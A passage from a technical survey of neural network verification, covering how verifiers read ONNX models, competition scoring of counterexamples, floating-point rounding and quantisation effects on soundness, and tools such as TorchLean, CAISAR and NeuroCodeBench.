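The user is also responsible for tracking what each dimension means. In the two-pixel example, the shape is [2,2] whether the channel or the pixel comes first. If an exporter changes the layout, X[0,1] refers to b0 instead of a1, but the query still passes the type check. A full-size colour image is safer, because [3,224,224] and [224,224,3] are different shapes.

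Queries can also refer to intermediate results by the name of the node output in the ONNX file. A new export or an optimisation may break such a query, since merging two nodes can remove the name. This is inconvenient, but the verifier will usually stop with an error.

The language has only one strict rule about model identity, which applies to properties that need two copies of a network. For example, to prove that raising one input never lowers the output, the query compares the network's outputs for two inputs. It declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first, which lets the verifier reuse its calculations. The user must then supply the same model file for both, and a different file that computes the same function is not allowed. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights. Neither keyword checks whether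 the verified file is the one in the product.

Queries about several networks could help check whether a rewritten model stays close to the original. An engineer can declare both networks, require equal inputs, and ask for an input on which their outputs differ by more than 0.01. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the difference δ between their outputs is at most 0.01 over the whole input set. Both files need the same opset. A "real" query would miss any difference caused by rounding.

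Adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 query, although most still had a version 1.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on the older file when they did not recognize a construct. Anyone relying on a verdict therefore needs to know which file the verifier read.

### Replaying counterexamples

To replay the competition's counterexamples, Ladner and colleagues used ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. The input must satisfy the property's conditions exactly. What happens next depends on the output that ONNX Runtime computes. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2:

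| Output in ONNX Runtime | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.01 | Correct |
| 1.99996 | Correct within tolerance |
| 1.9 | Incorrect |

In the middle class, the counterexample's output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴. Rounding may explain the difference, so the tool that reported the counterexample gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise another tool that reported "holds".

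Earlier competitions applied a tolerance to the property itself. This could make two contradictory answers correct, because a property can hold as written and fail for a slightly larger set of inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, also found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. They scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495, presumably because more counterexamples counted as valid and so more reports of "holds" were marked wrong. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which can report "holds" without a proof, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. Many of the competition's instances apparently lie within a millionth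 of the boundary between holding and failing, where the verdict depends on details of the arithmetic.

A counterexample file is supposed to contain the network's output as well as the input. For some tools, the output was missing or differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers discarded all these outputs and judged only the inputs. Brix and colleagues did the same in 2024, but also published an alternative ranking that penalised wrong outputs. Ignoring the outputs is fair for scoring, because the input is enough to check whether the property fails, but it discards direct evidence of how the tool read the model. If a verifier reports 0.7 for an input and ONNX Runtime computes 0.3, then v and f* differ, even if the input is a valid counterexample. An engineer should investigate this difference before trusting any "holds" result from the same tool.

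ONNX Runtime provides only one interpretation of the file, and a bug such as the padding error in its average pooling could make it reject a correct counterexample or accept an invalid one.

Seven other tools also had incorrect answers or missing counterexamples in 2026. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and SuperSimple 14, and the other four had between 1 and 10 each. The table doesn't separate false "holds" verdicts from faulty counterexamples, and apart from Agate's bug, the report gives no causes, so we can't tell from these figures how often a tool misread a model.

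### Why a false "holds" is harder to detect

The bug in the pooling example can produce either a false counterexample or a false "holds". If x2 ranges from 0 to 9 and the other values from 0 to 1, the faulty tool averages x2 and x3, calculates that the second output can reach 5, and returns (1, 1, 9, 1, 1) as a counterexample. Running that input in ONNX Runtime gives 1 for both outputs, which reveals the error within seconds. With the original ranges, where x4 could reach 9, the tool returned "holds" and gave no input to run, so the error could remain hidden.

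Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported every instance of the vision transformer benchmark as verified, and no other tool produced a counterexample to any of them. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's results were unsound.

Benchmark design can make this worse. The vision transformer benchmark's designers removed instances for which they could find a counterexample, to keep the problems difficult. This also removed the instances most likely to expose a false "holds", and Ladner and colleagues report the designers' warning that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The same team deliberately kept counterexamples in about 18% of the instances in its CIFAR-100 benchmark.

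The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every "holds" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check. This check would expose many errors in the verifier's reasoning, but not necessarily a misreading. A checker that starts from the verifier's internal representation will confirm a correct proof about the wrong network. To catch the pooling error, the checker would have to read the stride directly from the ONNX file.

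A simpler test, which catches many misreadings, is to give the verifier an input set containing only one point and compare the resulting bounds with ONNX Runtime's output for that point. For (1, 1, 1, 1, 9), the faulty tool computes 1 for the second output and ONNX Runtime computes 5. The test can also reveal a dropped bias, an ignored attribute or a wrong channel order, if the error changes the output at the chosen point. It needs no counterexample and takes little more time than running the network. It can't replace checks on the verifier's reasoning, because a faulty rule for bounding an operator may be exact for a single point and wrong for a larger set.

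### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test "holds" verdicts directly. They trained small networks that contain counterexamples known to the researchers but hard for a verifier to find. For each counterexample, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed input set and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the set. They attacked each network with much stronger searches, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the counterexamples that every search missed. The benchmark has 206 of these in 26 networks, plus 260 ordinary instances so that developers can't assume every "holds" is wrong.

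They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a time limit of 100 seconds. Three tools claimed to have proved properties that were false:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 20 | Wrong stride in auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 20 | The same bug |
| Marabou (2023) | Tanh and vision transformer | 29 of 38 | Unknown |

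The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs in which the tools split the problem by neuron state. When they split the input set instead, α,β-CROWN produced 7 false proofs and NeuralSAT produced 4.

Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, which reported that some sets of constraints had no solution although a counterexample existed. Marabou may have sent the wrong constraints, which would be a translation error, or Gurobi may have solved the right ones incorrectly, which would be a reasoning error. The benchmark therefore exposed one bug in how a tool interpreted an operator and another that nobody has explained. Neither is known to be in the code that loads ONNX files.

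This is weak evidence that the loaders are sound, because the benchmark covers few ways of misreading a file. Its networks take at most 75 numbers as input and use a handful of common operators. The benchmark could also easily miss an error in a verifier unless the error is large. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the input set and the computed bounds. On the networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when they had shrunk them by 26% to 50%.

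PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false results. But they also proved none of the ordinary instances on the average pooling networks, so the test was unlikely to expose a mistake in how they handle average pooling.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. Its designers limited it to operators that most verifiers support, and they list fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU and reshaping. Average pooling is not on the list, so this version would probably have missed the bug that the original benchmark exposed.

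## Does the deployed program compute what the ONNX file says?

A verifier that reads an ONNX file correctly proves properties of f*, but the product runs r. For a network that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, the outputs of f* and r usually agree to several digits and rarely give different labels. They are hardly ever identical, though, and researchers have built networks on which they disagree almost completely. A network that runs on 8-bit integers needs its own analysis, because using 8-bit integers changes the computation far more than ordinary rounding does.

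### What can change between the file and the processor

A runtime picks a ready-made routine, called a kernel, for each operator, while generated C code goes through a compiler that turns it into instructions for the processor. Along the way, people and tools make choices that ONNX leaves open:

| Choice | Who or what makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Engineer or conversion tool | 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit |
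| Order of additions | Kernel, compiler or processor | Eight partial sums instead of one |
| Fused operators | Runtime or compiler | One GELU operator instead of several simpler ones |
| Convolution algorithm | Runtime, sometimes at start-up | Winograd's method instead of direct sums |
| Approximation of exp and tanh | Maths library | Two libraries differ in the last digit |
| Quantisation | Engineer | 8-bit integers instead of floating point |

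Hardware limits force some of these changes. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes a rewrite for processors that can't average a large image in one step. The tool splits the operation into two steps. For a 32×32 image, it might average each of sixteen 8×8 blocks, then average the sixteen results. The answer is the same in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds at different points.

A software update can have a similar effect. A 2026 change to ONNX Runtime, *Update the NCHWc transformer to handle more patterns*, turns some multiplications into convolutions to avoid rearranging data in memory. The same ONNX file may therefore run through different kernels after an update, so an assessor needs to know the runtime version as well as the file.

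### How rounding changes a result

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. Take the sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

In single precision (32-bit), (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 gives 0 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24 before the subtraction. Double precision (64-bit) has 53 significant bits, enough to store 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first, as in (2^24 - 2^24) + 1.

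This problem occurs at much smaller numbers in shorter formats. In float16, which has 11 significant bits, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. In bfloat16, which has 8, 256 + 1 gives 256. Engineers often use these formats for speed, and ONNX Runtime's *Transformer Model Optimization Tool Overview* describes an option to convert models to float16 for that reason.

Many processors can also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. On a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds from 1.0201 to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused instruction subtracts 1.02 from the unrounded product and returns 0.0001.

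Rounding can even break a property that provably holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, which computes x/(|x| + 1) and replaces the sigmoid function because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, raising x never lowers the output. In 32-bit C code, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up too far. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would therefore prove a property that the program violates.

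Functions such as exp and tanh add another source of variation, because a computer can only approximate them. The same paper points out that their results in C depend on the maths library. One library, MUSL, guarantees a correctly rounded square root but only small errors for other functions. CORE-MATH aims to always return the nearest representable number, and any two libraries that do this give the same result. The generated C code alone therefore doesn't determine r, so the assessor also needs the compiler settings and the library.

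### How large the differences usually are

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which two Intel processors computed a confidence of 0.98742348 for a picture of a shirt and an AMD processor computed 0.98742346. For a borderline picture, the Intel processors classified it as "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 and the AMD processor classified it as "coat" with 0.49999996. The rounding differences are tiny in both cases, but they change the label of the second picture because it is so close to the boundary between the two classes.

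Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow. The same model and input produced up to 26 different outputs. Among the 64 configurations without a graphics processor, every model gave at least three different outputs, although each machine gave the same output every time. The differences came mainly from the number of cores and the width of the processor's vector instructions, which add several numbers at once. Both determine how a long sum is split into partial sums.

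On graphics processors, 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable on the same machine. TensorFlow timed several convolution algorithms just before the first run and kept the fastest for each layer. It timed each algorithm only once, so other work on the machine could change which one it chose. In 33 runs of one model on one input, a single NVIDIA P100 produced four different outputs.

Winograd's method shows why the choice of algorithm matters. It computes neighbouring outputs of a convolution together, which saves multiplications but adds intermediate steps. Suppose the filter is (1, 0, 0) and the inputs under it are d0, d1 and d2. The output should simply be d0, but Winograd's method computes

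(d0 − d2) + (d1 + d2)/2 + (d2 − d1)/2.

The terms with d1 and d2 cancel in exact arithmetic. But with d0 = 1, d1 = 0 and d2 = 2^25, single precision rounds 1 − 2^25 to −2^25, and the result is 0 instead of 1. Inputs that differ this much in magnitude are unusual, but smaller errors of the same kind occur in ordinary networks.

If the runtime can choose a different algorithm each time the product starts, r is a set of functions, and a verdict has to cover all of them. TensorFlow has a setting that picks the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. This makes outputs on one machine more predictable, but different graphics processors support different algorithms, so their outputs can still differ.

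Agreement between machines is also limited evidence that their outputs are close to f*. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a group of processors produced three different outputs instead of nine. Coarser rounding hides small differences between the machines' outputs but moves all the outputs further from f*.

Changed labels were rare for natural images in these experiments, and Rane's full-precision conversions are consistent with this. But a verdict must also cover artificial inputs, and Schlögl and colleagues had shown earlier that a search can find some that different machines label differently.

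Low-precision language models have a worse record. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in two programs for running such models. It attributed about 19.4% of them to numerical precision alone, for example in bfloat16 additions, with no mistake in the program's logic. This is a share of reported errors, not a failure rate. *Scalpel* (2025) tested frameworks for running networks in cars and traced their inconsistent results to mismatched implementations and randomness as well as precision errors.

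### Why a bound on the ideal function is not enough

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, even if the output varies from run to run. Verifiers are usually designed to be theoretically sound, but a user who wants to know how the deployed program behaves needs practical soundness.

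A verifier that uses interval analysis can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that this method is practically sound if the verifier follows the program's order of operations and uses the same precision, because the program's values then stay within the verifier's bounds at each step. For example, if two numbers lie within the verifier's intervals, their exact sum lies between the sums of the bounds, and rounding it to the nearest number can't move it past bounds that the verifier has rounded outwards.

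They also prove that the guarantee fails in general if the order or precision differs. For example, computing the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision gives 0, but the exact answer is 1.

| Verifier's calculation | Interval | Contains the exact answer, 1 | Contains the program's output, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, single precision | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Subtraction first, single precision | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |
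| Same order, double precision | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |

All three intervals correctly bound the ideal function. The two tighter ones would let a verifier "prove" that the output is always positive, although the program returns 0. A more accurate verifier can therefore make the problem worse, because its narrow interval leaves out the less accurate program's errors.

Szász and colleagues tested existing verifiers on networks they had altered to behave normally in one computing environment and fail in another, for instance when the order of additions or the precision changed. In some environments, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. None of the ten verifier configurations they tried was sound on all the tests.

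These networks were built to fail, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure ordinary rounding error. It does refute the claim that a theoretically sound verifier guarantees the behaviour of any deployed network. A company that trained its own network has little reason to expect such a failure, but one that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust can't use an ordinary verifier to rule out deliberate tampering.

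Researchers had already shown that rounding can undermine verifiers. For example, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. Both were complete, so their analysis left no margin for rounding error. It seemed possible that a cruder method, which underestimates how robust a network is, would leave enough margin to absorb that error.

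Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this idea on a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total size. At the sizes people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3, it found none among the certified test images. Murray then altered the networks to amplify their rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier declared 9,549 of 10,000 images robust. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the program labelled differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, which labels small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

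The searches on ordinary networks are reassuring but can't prove that no false certificate exists. The altered networks had almost the same accuracy as the originals, so an accuracy test would not have distinguished them. An assessor needs a bound on the rounding error.

### Verifying for a known deployment environment

Measurements on test samples, like those at Airbus Helicopters, can't provide such a bound for a whole input set, but Murray's method calculates one. It certifies that every input within a distance ε of x gets the same label if, for each rival label,

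lead at x − Lε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0.

The lead is the top score minus the rival's, as computed by the deployed program. L bounds how fast the lead can change with the input in exact arithmetic. E(x) bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every input within ε. For example, if the lead is 0.5, L = 1, ε = 0.3 and the error bounds are 0.01 and 0.02, then 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17, which is positive, so the certificate is valid. This is the margin condition from the opening section, with a calculated bound in place of the unknown δ.

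Most of the rounding comes from long sums of products. For a sum of n products, the relevant factor is at most

(1 + u)^n − 1,

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding: 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−11 in float16. Multiplying this factor by the sum of the products' absolute values bounds nearly all of the error, apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the factor in the first layer is about 0.005% in single precision and 47% in float16. The bound is valid for any order of additions. The verifier therefore has to know the number format but not how the kernel splits its sums, which is a great advantage when the runtime keeps such details hidden.

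The price is that some networks lose certificates. This is the percentage of test inputs that the method certified as robust:

| Network | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

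The extra measurements come from also running the network in double precision. This shows how far the deployed program deviates at x and gives a tighter estimate of the numbers inside the network. Certifying one input took a few milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, proved almost nothing in its single-precision mode on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison.

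The method certified nothing in float16. It covers dense networks with ReLU, but not functions, such as tanh, whose computation introduces rounding. The theory also excludes fused operators and special kernels, so it doesn't yet apply to a product whose runtime uses Winograd's method. Murray didn't run the networks in TensorFlow, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers this case, but it lacks the machine-checked proofs that support the main results.

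Another approach is to find out exactly what the program does. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructed how the Python library NumPy adds up numbers on one Apple laptop chip. If there are fewer than eight numbers, NumPy adds them one after another. Otherwise, it uses eight running totals within blocks of 128. The paper confirmed the reconstruction by checking that its results matched NumPy's to the last bit. The tool FPRev can automate part of this work.

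*Hawkeye* (2026) does something similar for the matrix units in graphics processors. It feeds them products that should cancel and checks which groups do so without affecting the final bits. This reveals which products the hardware adds together first. A verifier that followed the recovered order and precision would satisfy the condition in Szász and colleagues' positive result. The analysis would apply only to that chip and software version, so an engineer would have to repeat it after an update.

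Engineers can also make results repeatable by fixing the order of additions, but as *CertiSum* (2026) points out, two implementations that fix different orders can still disagree. *CertiSum* instead describes exact accumulation, in which the computer adds all the numbers without rounding, in a register wide enough to hold every digit, and rounds once at the end. Every order then gives the same bits, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 always gives 1. The paper is about training large models, but the arithmetic would work equally well in a deployed network. Rounding would still occur between layers and in functions such as tanh.

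### Quantised networks are different functions

Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, which saves memory and lets a network run on cheap processors. Each integer q stands for the value

s(q − z),

where s is a scale and z is the integer that represents zero. With s = 0.1 and z = 0, the weight 0.54 becomes the integer 5, which stands for 0.5. So does the weight 0.46. If a network computes the scores 0.54x and 0.46x, a verifier can prove that the first label wins for every positive x. In the quantised network, both scores are 0.5x and the labels tie.

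We can therefore conclude little about the quantised network from the verdict on the floating-point one unless someone bounds the difference between the two. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates such a bound using zonotopes, a type of set that PyRAT also uses. This bound can serve as δ in the margin condition.

The alternative is to verify the quantised network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and defines the arithmetic by its number of bits, rounding rule and overflow rule. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, translate the exact integer operations into an optimisation problem, for processors without floating-point arithmetic. Engineers who verify the quantised network should quantise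 it before giving it to the verifier, so that f* is already the integer function.

Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the register, so the order of additions can't affect the result. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting a model to integer arithmetic removed all differences between machines.

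The additions are only part of the program. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes the full sequence for a small controller. Each layer adds its products in a wide register, applies ReLU, then rescales the total and clips it to the range of the next layer. A lookup table replaces tanh at the end. Rescaling needs a rounding rule, because one device may store a scaled total of 2.5 as 2 and another may store it as 3. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021) describes such differences between the drivers of Android phones. Integer arithmetic makes r identical across devices only if they also share the rounding rule, the overflow rule and the lookup tables.

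Testing can easily miss the inputs on which quantisation matters. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) found that quantisation errors in a set of image classifiers were rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occurred. The paper proposes computing the leading digits of each result first and adding more only until the answer is certain. For example, the sign is often enough to decide whether ReLU outputs zero. In one network, about 92% of 8.9 million comparisons needed only the first block of digits, though a few between equal values needed over a thousand. The software version works, but the hardware that would make it fast is still in development.

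## Can the translation be proved correct, or avoided?

Most of the checks described so far compare two versions of a network on a limited number of inputs, so a fault can escape them. Researchers have tried four ways to get a stronger guarantee. Each relies on the proof tool itself and on some other software that nobody has proved correct:

| Approach | What it proves | What the user still has to trust |
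|---|---|---|
| Run and verify one shared graph | A property of the graph that the program executes | The import of ONNX files and the fast routines on the processor |
| Send every model through one front end | A property of the file that the front end writes | The front end, and each verifier's reading of that file |
| Verify the generated C code | A property of the C program, including its rounding | The code generator, the compiler and the maths library |
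| Compare each translation with its original | A bound on the difference between two versions | The parser that reads both |

### One graph for running and proving

George and colleagues built TorchLean inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Engineers write a network much as they would in PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph in which each operator has an exact mathematical definition. TorchLean both runs this graph and computes bounds on it, so no exporter comes between the network that runs and the network the proof describes.

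The definitions do not specify the type of number. The neuron from the opening section, for example, computes 2a − b − 1.5. With exact numbers, the graph gives −0.3 for a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. With 32-bit numbers, it gives a rounded version of that result. With intervals, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives the range −0.3 to 0.3. All three calculations use the same definition, so the bias cannot be missing from only one of them.

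George and colleagues proved that, for the operators they cover, the interval bounds always contain the values that the graph computes. They also proved that translating a program into a graph preserves its results, but only for a restricted class of programs. They leave a proof for everything a user can write in TorchLean to future work.

External verifiers can provide tighter bounds without having to be trusted. The verifier supplies its bounds for every node, and a checker in Lean recalculates each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it. If the checker gets −0.3 to 0.3, it can accept a claimed range of −0.4 to 0.4 but not −0.2 to 0.2. A bug in the verifier can therefore prevent a proof, but it can't make the checker accept false bounds.

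A network that already exists as an ONNX file still has to be translated by code that Lean doesn't check. A Python script reads the file and its VNN-LIB property and writes both in JSON, which Lean then turns into a graph. If the script dropped the neuron's bias, every later step could be correct and the proof would still be about the wrong network. George and colleagues describe the script as an explicit boundary that people can audit. That is an improvement on import code buried in a large verifier, but someone still has to audit the script.

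The proofs also don't cover the C and CUDA code that TorchLean uses to run operators quickly on graphics processors. TorchLean has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but a theorem about a deployed program must state the assumption that the hardware follows this model. An assessor can at least see the assumption and test it. The exact model is usually too slow to run. One stage in the search for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds under the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

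The networks in the verification tests are small. One is a single-layer classifier for 8×8 images of digits, with 650 weights and biases. Lean certified it as robust on 318 of 360 test images. George and colleagues also tried 30 properties of digit networks in the competition's format. Lean proved none of them with plain intervals and 6 with tighter bounds. An external program found good enough bounds for 13, but a property counts as proved only once Lean has checked its bounds. The 6 proofs are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems because the checker used fast 64-bit arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't check.

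TorchLean also includes small examples of mistakes that change a network's meaning without causing an error. In one, a classifier processes several images at once and adds a bias to their scores. Suppose there are two images and two classes, the scores for the first image are (2, 2.5), and the bias is (1, 0). Adding the bias by class gives (3, 2.5), so the first class scores higher. Adding it by image instead raises both of the first image's scores by 1, giving (3, 3.5), so the second class scores higher. The result has the right shape either way. TorchLean makes expanding the bias to fit the table of scores an explicit step, so the programmer has to specify whether it is added by class or by image.

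Other examples include a language model that can use later words when it should use only earlier ones, a numerically unstable formula that overflows in 32-bit arithmetic, and conflicting padding conventions. They show that TorchLean's definitions are precise enough to expose such mistakes. George and colleagues wrote them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how many real faults the method would catch.

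### One front end for many verifiers

One well-tested reader could replace much of the code that verifiers each use to read models. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from CEA, which also develops PyRAT. CAISAR turns each model into a graph in its own Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). It accepts ONNX files, NNet files (another network format) and support vector machines (a different type of classifier). NIR supports only some of the 193 operators ONNX had at the time. From the graph, CAISAR can write ONNX files and properties for verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, and logical formulas for general-purpose solvers. It supports nine tools in all.

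CAISAR lets the user state a property once, in a language more expressive than the older VNN-LIB, and moves whatever the verifiers' language can't express into the network. For instance, one ACAS Xu property requires a score to be at most 1,500, but the network computes a rescaled score s, and the original score is about 373.95s + 7.52. Anyone writing the property by hand has to convert the limit to (1,500 − 7.52)/373.95 ≈ 3.99, and a mistake would lead to a correct proof of the wrong property. With CAISAR, the user writes the limit of 1,500 and the conversion formula, which the tool adds to the network's graph.

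A shared reader saves each verifier's developers from writing code for NNet files or support vector machines, but it also makes every verdict depend on the same code. If CAISAR's reader got the stride of average pooling wrong, as auto_LiRPA once did, it would write a new ONNX file with the wrong stride. All the verifiers would read that file correctly and return the same false verdict. If each verifier read the original file with its own code, differing verdicts might expose the mistake. Engineers can easily reduce this risk by running the original file and CAISAR's version in ONNX Runtime on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

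The verifiers' own ONNX parsers don't disappear either, because each tool still has to read the file that CAISAR writes. Alberti and colleagues checked ten ACAS Xu properties with and without the conversion inside the network, which shouldn't change any verdict. The tools coped badly with the edited networks:

- PyRAT proved six of the original properties, but only two of them in the edited version before its time ran out.
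- nnenum crashed on three edited networks, because of a known bug in its ONNX parser.
- Marabou rejected all the edited networks, because it doesn't support the operator that joins lists of numbers.
- maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, supports more operators but reported counterexamples to three properties that have none.

maraboupy also reported a counterexample to an original property that Marabou itself had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect a mismatch in precision, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones. If they are right, the front end and the verifier disagreed about a detail of the very format that was supposed to connect them.

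The evidence for CAISAR's own translation is limited but encouraging. Alberti and colleagues used a support vector machine that classifies digits to compare PyRAT's verdicts on the translated model with those of SAVer, a verifier for such machines. The verdicts matched on all ten test cases, two of which violated the property. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per case, 350 to 550 times as long as SAVer.

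### Verifying the C program

Verifiers for ordinary software can analyse a network after a code generator has turned it into C. The user adds the property to the program as assumptions about the inputs and an assertion about the output. For the neuron above, a simplified version looks like this:

```
float a = any_float();
float b = any_float();
assume(a >= 0.9f && a <= 1.1f);
assume(b >= 0.4f && b <= 0.6f);
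float y = 2.0f*a - b - 1.5f;
assert(y <= 0.4f);
```

The verifier must decide whether the assertion can fail for any pair of 32-bit numbers that meets the assumptions. It follows the program's order of operations and rounds after each operation. A correct "holds" verdict therefore covers rounding, which many neural network verifiers ignore.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 such programs. They range from single functions such as tanh to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The right answer is "holds" for 450 of them and "violated" for 462. For properties of functions with a single input, the researchers could often establish the answer by trying every 32-bit number. For others, they built the network so that the answer followed from its design. They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time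 per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "violated" | Wrongly "holds" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Of all runs, 86% ended without a verdict, 11% were correct and 3% were wrong. Of the 1,018 runs that did give a definite verdict, 225 (22%) were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were false alarms, but ten were false "holds" verdicts, all from PeSCo on networks that encode logical formulas.

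Many of the wrong verdicts involved functions such as exp, whose code the verifiers didn't have. When the researchers supplied the code from the maths library MUSL, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no mistakes on these programs and solved about as many correctly as before. CPAchecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts, but most of them were wrong.

The tools also do poorly on larger networks. On single layers with 2 to 10 values, they solved 42% of the programs on average. On control networks from the neural network competition, the average fell to 3%, and CBMC was the only tool that solved any. On a second group from the competition, no tool solved any programs. These networks have only 64 to 512 neurons. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

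ESBMC's history also shows the value of tests with known answers. The researchers, who all help to develop ESBMC, found that an error in one of its proof methods had caused a surge of wrong verdicts in 2022 and 2023. Nobody noticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared, after which the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

In this approach, the code generator, onnx2c, is a trusted translator. If the product contains the same C code that the verifier examined, the verdict applies to the product even if onnx2c has a bug, but the team still needs separate evidence that the C code implements the ONNX model. If the product runs the ONNX file in ONNX Runtime instead, onnx2c only adds another translation that can go wrong.

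Some indirect evidence suggests that onnx2c works for simple networks. The researchers took 208 competition properties for which other tools had reported counterexamples and ran those counterexamples through the generated C code. For 206 of the properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property. They dropped the other two from the collection. A serious mistake in onnx2c would probably have invalidated the counterexamples for many more properties, although these networks use few operators and a counterexample can remain valid despite a small error.

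Splitting the program into operators makes larger networks manageable. In the LeNet-5 project of Sá and colleagues, each proof took less than a second on average. But the students wrote the contracts by hand and mainly proved memory safety, while the tools in NeuroCodeBench work automatically and try to check what the network computes, which is harder.

### Checking each translation

A translator doesn't have to be correct for every model if someone checks its output each time. Compiler researchers call this translation validation. For neural networks, an engineer can use a VNN-LIB 2.0 query to check whether two versions of a network ever differ by more than a stated amount. If the verifier handles only one network at a time, the engineer can merge the two versions into a larger network that feeds both the same input and subtracts their outputs. A proven limit on the difference can then serve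 as δ in the margin condition.

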